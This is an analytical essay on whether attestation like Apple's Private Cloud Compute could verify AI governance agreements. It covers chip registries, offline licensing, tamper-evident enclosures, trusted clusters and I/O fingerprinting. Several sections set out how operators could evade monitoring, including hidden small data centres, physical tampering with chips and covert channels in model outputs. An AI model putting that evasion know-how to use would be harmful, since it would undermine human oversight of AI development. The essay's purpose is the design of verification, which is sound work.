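PCC answers requests from ordinary phones every day, and measured programs could record much of what an overseer of AI wants to know. It is tempting to conclude that a regulator could check a developer's servers much as an iPhone checks Apple's. That conclusion depends on five premises about the circumstances of the check:

1. Someone who gets bad evidence, or none, can refuse to go on, and the refusal prevents the harm.
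2. The operator wants to be believed.
3. The relying party knows about every machine that matters.
4. Someone other than the adversary guards the hardware.
5. Both sides accept the root of trust.

All five are at least roughly true of PCC. In AI governance, whether they hold depends partly on who is checking whom. A national regulator can call on courts and inspectors, but a state checking a rival under a treaty has only the access the rival has granted and whatever its own intelligence services find out.

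### Refusing without a client device

A PCC server needs the user's request to do its work, and the iPhone sends that request only after the check succeeds. A failed check therefore prevents the leak without anyone having to notice the bad server, prove anything about it or punish anyone.

A company that trains its own model already has the chips, the data and the code. If its attestation fails, or it never sends one, the training continues. The regulator may have learned something, but it has nothing it can withhold to stop the training.

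With PCC, the phone refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in the public log, which protects the phone's user. Regulators could try to have browsers and phones similarly refuse any public chatbot server whose software lacks a required filter against weapons instructions. This would work for users who want the filter, but it is meant to stop users who don't, and they would switch to a browser without the check. A safeguard against misuse has to be enforced somewhere the user cannot bypass it.

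Several other parties hold something that a developer or its customers need:

| Who could refuse | What they would withhold | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a model's weights | The decryption key, from machines that fail attestation | The owner's own use of the model |
| Cloud provider | Rented chips, from customers running unlogged software | Developers with their own data centres |
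| Exporter or export authority | Chips, from buyers who reject checks | Chips already delivered |
| Licensing authority, through a lock in the chip | Computation, after a licence runs out | Chips without the lock |
| Regulator | Permission to sell the model | Use inside the company |

Weight owners already release keys this way to protect their models from the companies that host them. The method does not restrict the developer, who has had the unencrypted weights since training ended. A law could change that by requiring developers to train on attested machines that export only encrypted weights, but someone would have to enforce it.

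The cloud provider comes closest to the iPhone's position, because it can refuse a job before it starts. It can't do this when the developer owns the data centre. Google, which both develops models and runs a cloud, would have to refuse its own jobs.

Exporters can also refuse a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The checks cover where a chip is, who has acquired it or rents time on it, and whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, could carry them out itself or leave them to exporters or accredited auditors. An exporter cannot take back a delivered chip, but it can decline the next order, so a buyer who wants newer chips has a continuing reason to cooperate.

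Offline licensing would extend the refusal to chips that have already been sold. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, a chip periodically sends a verifier certificates of the work it has done. The verifier checks them and returns a signed confirmation. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the chip limits its own performance.

The time limit matters a great deal. Suppose a confirmation lasts 30 days and a cluster has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40 per cent of its peak. An operator that stops reporting on the first day can still do

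10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

before the chips slow down. That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A one-day confirmation would cut the figure to about 3.5 × 10²³, but then a communication fault lasting a day would also stop every lawful service running on those chips.

A state would hesitate to buy chips that a rival could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a milder arrangement, in which the operator's own side grants the licences from a known set of chips, and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier learns which clusters are requesting licences but cannot shut any of them down, so it would have to respond by other means.

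*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on offline licensing without waiting for more ambitious designs, such as guarantee processors. Neither approach can help with the millions of chips already in use unless chipmakers can add the licensing lock through a firmware update that owners cannot avoid or undo.

If nobody can withhold anything from a developer that fails to attest, a law or treaty can penalize the failure instead. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where other states may presume that a state refusing to cooperate is in violation. An AI agreement could go further and define the refusal as a breach. But the penalty may come too late, because by the time a regulator has established that a missing attestation was not a network fault, the developer may have finished the model, and weights are easy to copy.

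### The operator's reasons for wanting proof

Apple markets its products on privacy, so it gains customers when people believe its claims. It would gain little from reading a random sample of users' requests, and getting caught would hurt its business. Apple therefore publishes software it could have kept private and pays people to find flaws in it. The flaws outsiders have reported so far look accidental, and Apple had good reason to fix them.

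A developer or a state under an AI agreement may have more to gain from breaking the rules. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected violation, *L* the loss if others detect it, and *q* the chance of detection. Cheating pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, that is, when *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the gain is worth 100 and the loss from being caught is 300, a 25 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable. If the loss is only 25, the chance has to reach 80 per cent. A regulator can set the loss by law, but between states it depends on whether the injured party will impose sanctions or withdraw from the agreement, both of which also hurt that party.

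Attestation for AI governance also has to withstand an operator with a motive to cheat. An unmeasured configuration file on an ordinary cloud server is an oversight, but a treaty party trying to cheat would look for one and use it. Baker and colleagues assume that a government may have coordinated the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to work together against the verifier. Several security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually consider. It also means the verifier can't use the usual remedy of trusting one of those companies to check another. A cheat needs to defeat only one part of the system, so the chance of catching a large violation is roughly that of the weakest check.

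However, states have reasons to invite scrutiny. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it. A state that wants its rival to hold back has to offer evidence that it is holding back too. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker and colleagues note, although each could have used the information to choose targets.

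A state may want to be believed, but a cheating state wants that as much as an honest one. Apple is unusual because it accepts checks in places where its customers would never have looked. Treaty parties have to negotiate for the same access, and a party that is hiding something will bargain hardest over the places where it is hidden.

National regulators have an easier job, since most companies value their licences and reputations. A company that already follows a costly rule also has reason to want compliance to be provable, because the regulator can then hold its competitors to the same rule.

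Inspectors from a rival state might try to steal the AI model they are checking, a risk Apple doesn't face when iPhones verify its servers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools can do this without exposing what states or firms want to protect. Logged hashes and escrowed code partly meet this goal. An international agency would arouse less suspicion than a rival government, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would lack a major state's intelligence services.

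A signature can't show an operator's intentions, so Baker and colleagues also want to rely on people. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models, any of whom might report a violation or give it away in an interview. Staff at a chip manufacturer could also expose an attack on the attestation hardware, because changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval.

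If attestation, power measurements and interviews were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it about 66 per cent of the time. Their independence is doubtful when one government directs the whole effort. It could confine the work to a few vetted people under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of staff who need to know about the work.

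### Machines that never report

Apple could keep a warehouse of unlisted servers without harming PCC users, because no iPhone would send them data. Users only need assurance about the servers that request their data, and each of those must present evidence.

In AI governance, the main worry is undeclared hardware. A developer could attest to every chip in its declared data centre and train the forbidden model somewhere else, so attestation is of little use until the verifier knows where the chips are.

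*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates the control of new chips from the search for existing ones. New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared building. If a government blocked the tracking, the other parties could try to halt the factory's production or cut off its supplies. Ansari warns that manufacturing will not stay this concentrated indefinitely.

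Attestation would make such a registry more useful, because each chip holds its own key and can identify itself when challenged. Suppose a registry lists 50,000 chips in one building and each must answer a challenge once a day. If 600 don't answer, an inspector knows which ones to ask for. Some will be missing because of routine hardware failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a figure of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, drawn from Meta's training of Llama 3, which would mean about 24 failures a day in this building. The operator would have to show the inspector the failed chips or explain where they went.

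Records are incomplete for chips that left the factory before any registry existed. Koopmanschap and Barten use the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had located data centres housing 15 per cent of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

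How easily anyone could find those sites depends on their size. The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The last two columns use the same rate per chip as the licensing example:

| Size of site | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days | 29 days |
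| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years |

Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to find data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Electricity records help little with the smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the container in the last row. The classifier's result below 10 MW rests on only four sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to conceal them.

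The proposed rules cover computing clusters too small for satellites to detect. A 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so limits have to fall over time to stay relevant, which makes violations harder to find each year.

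Inspections can make up for some of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet. Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. They also suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for small buyers. The exemption would need care, since a hundred front companies buying a hundred chips each would hold 10,000 in total.

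Hiding a data centre also involves more people who might reveal it. A state could avoid satellites by building under the sea, for example, but it would probably need one of the few firms with experience of underwater data centres. Evidence from such people could take months to arrive, unlike the result of the iPhone's check. Inspectors also have to know which site to visit, and a treaty may not oblige the host to let them in.

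### When the suspect holds the building

PCC users worry mainly about outsiders, dishonest employees and mistakes, and the guards at the data centres help protect them against all three.

An AI developer under inspection employs the people who guard its servers, so it can move a server to a laboratory and work on it for a year without anyone raising the alarm.

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated the protections of confidential computing products. The Confidential Computing Consortium leaves long, invasive attacks on a chip outside the scope of its definition. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers built these environments to resist attackers who control the machine's software, which is why the commercial products are joint efforts between a chip maker and a cloud operator. Part of the security comes from the physical security of the operator's building,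 and that protection is missing when the operator is the suspect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) similarly judges that the H100's confidential mode does not fully address well-resourced attackers, a group that includes governments.

Chip makers can fix some firmware after selling a chip, but they usually can't fix the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

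The size of a large training run gives the verifier some protection. To misreport the run, an operator would have to defeat the hardware on thousands of chips, unless it found one flaw it could exploit on all of them through software. Tampering with that many machines by hand takes time and staff, and it leaves traces if someone has taken steps to ensure that it does.

This is the argument for tamper-evident enclosures, sealed cases that show whether anyone has opened them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes putting each AI chip in such a case with its guarantee processor. For verification, the case only has to show that someone opened it, because inspectors can examine a random sample, as in Shavit's scheme. If an operator has opened 1 case in 100, an inspector who examines 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

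An inspection may reveal a violation only months after it happened. An agreement that has to prevent violations needs a case that responds to tampering by permanently disabling the chip before an attacker can extract its keys. Such a case is much harder to build, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip. Someone the verifier trusts also has to watch the sealed cases being installed, or the operator could seal in a chip it had already altered.

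Cameras could cover the periods between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses tamper-evident cameras at nuclear sites, and most data centres already have cameras, though their footage goes to the operator.

Another approach is to move the sensitive part of the check to a building that both sides guard. In what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the verifier supplies and runs a small set of machines in an inner room. The developer controls the outer room, searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals, and limits how much information can go out. The developer's weights and data enter the cluster, where the verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other has controlled alone. However, the method checks only the work that the developer declares, and the developer still controls the main data centre.

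A regulator's situation is closer to Apple's when the company it oversees rents chips from a cloud provider, which guards the machines and can report what it sees. But the provider also sells to that company and may own shares in it, so its guards are less impartial than an inspector's.

### Whose signature would Beijing accept?

iPhone owners can accept Apple's control of PCC's attestation keys because they already trust Apple with the phone.

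A national regulator may be better placed than Apple's users, who must trust Apple to certify its own chips. If an American or European regulator inspects a developer that uses Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia, not the developer, certifies the chips, and Nvidia would risk its whole business by lying for one customer. This advantage disappears when a developer designs its own chips, as Google does.

If a treaty let Chinese inspectors check an American data centre built like PCC on Google Cloud, with hardware that Intel, Nvidia and Google certify, they could verify the signatures. But all three companies are subject to American law, and the American government is the party whose conduct is in question. The inspectors could not tell whether a signed claim was true or whether the government had ordered the companies to certify a false one. American inspectors would have the same problem with a Chinese data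 centre that used Huawei chips.

Apple's rule of two independent vendors would give the inspectors little more assurance, because the suspect may be able to direct both.

A vendor from each side would be different. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, so a machine could in principle need signatures from both an American and a Chinese root of trust. Each government would rely on its own. Three difficulties follow:

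- The Chinese chip would have to measure the software itself. If it merely signed a measurement that it received from the American processor, it would add nothing.
- An American developer would have to put a rival's hardware inside the machines that hold its most valuable secrets, and would fear both spying and sabotage.
- Either vendor could stop the machine from passing the check by refusing to sign.

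A chip from a third country would lessen the second fear, but each government would then have to believe that the other could not pressure the chip's maker.

Instead of choosing a vendor, the two sides could examine the hardware until neither has to take the maker's word. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work:

1. The chip's designer discloses the design of at least the parts that provide security.
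2. Inspectors take chips at random, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the design.
3. Both sides search the design for back doors.
4. They revoke the designer's usual authority to approve firmware and give it to a party they have agreed on.
5. They produce the reference values jointly, by running an approved start-up sequence in an environment that both trust.

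Destroying 300 chips in the second step, at $30,000 each, would cost $9 million plus the laboratory work, and would give the same 95 per cent chance of detecting tampering if 1 chip in 100 had been altered. It would not catch a flaw in the design, because every chip would share it. Catching a design flaw depends on the third step, which would have to work on some of the most complicated objects anyone manufactures. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, an April 2026 survey of the available methods by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nvidia would also have to show its designs to outsiders, which it has good commercial reasons not to do.

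Some researchers are looking for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* considers the case in which the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. It has the GPU solve puzzles that require a lot of arithmetic or memory and observes how it responds, since a GPU that is busy with other work should respond differently from an idle one. The paper tests whether these signals track actual use but does not propose a protocol that a treaty could adopt.

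*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* avoids the shared root of trust in another way. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all passing data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a trusted cluster to check against the declared work. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

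Neither side has to trust the other's processors in this device. Passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any electronics, give each side its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. The device also needs random numbers, to overwrite spare fields in the data packets that could carry hidden messages. Each side commits to a secret number, *a* or *b*, before either reveals it, and the device uses

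*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where ⊕ combines the two bit by bit. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot steer *r*.

Nobody has yet built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The largest remaining leak is through the AI models' answers, because small variations between runs can hide messages. In the researchers' worst-case calculation, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would shrink this leak.

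The device records only what crosses the boundary, so an operator could still train a forbidden model and use it inside the building. The design also assumes someone is physically monitoring the site, because one unrecorded cable or radio link would carry data past every splitter.
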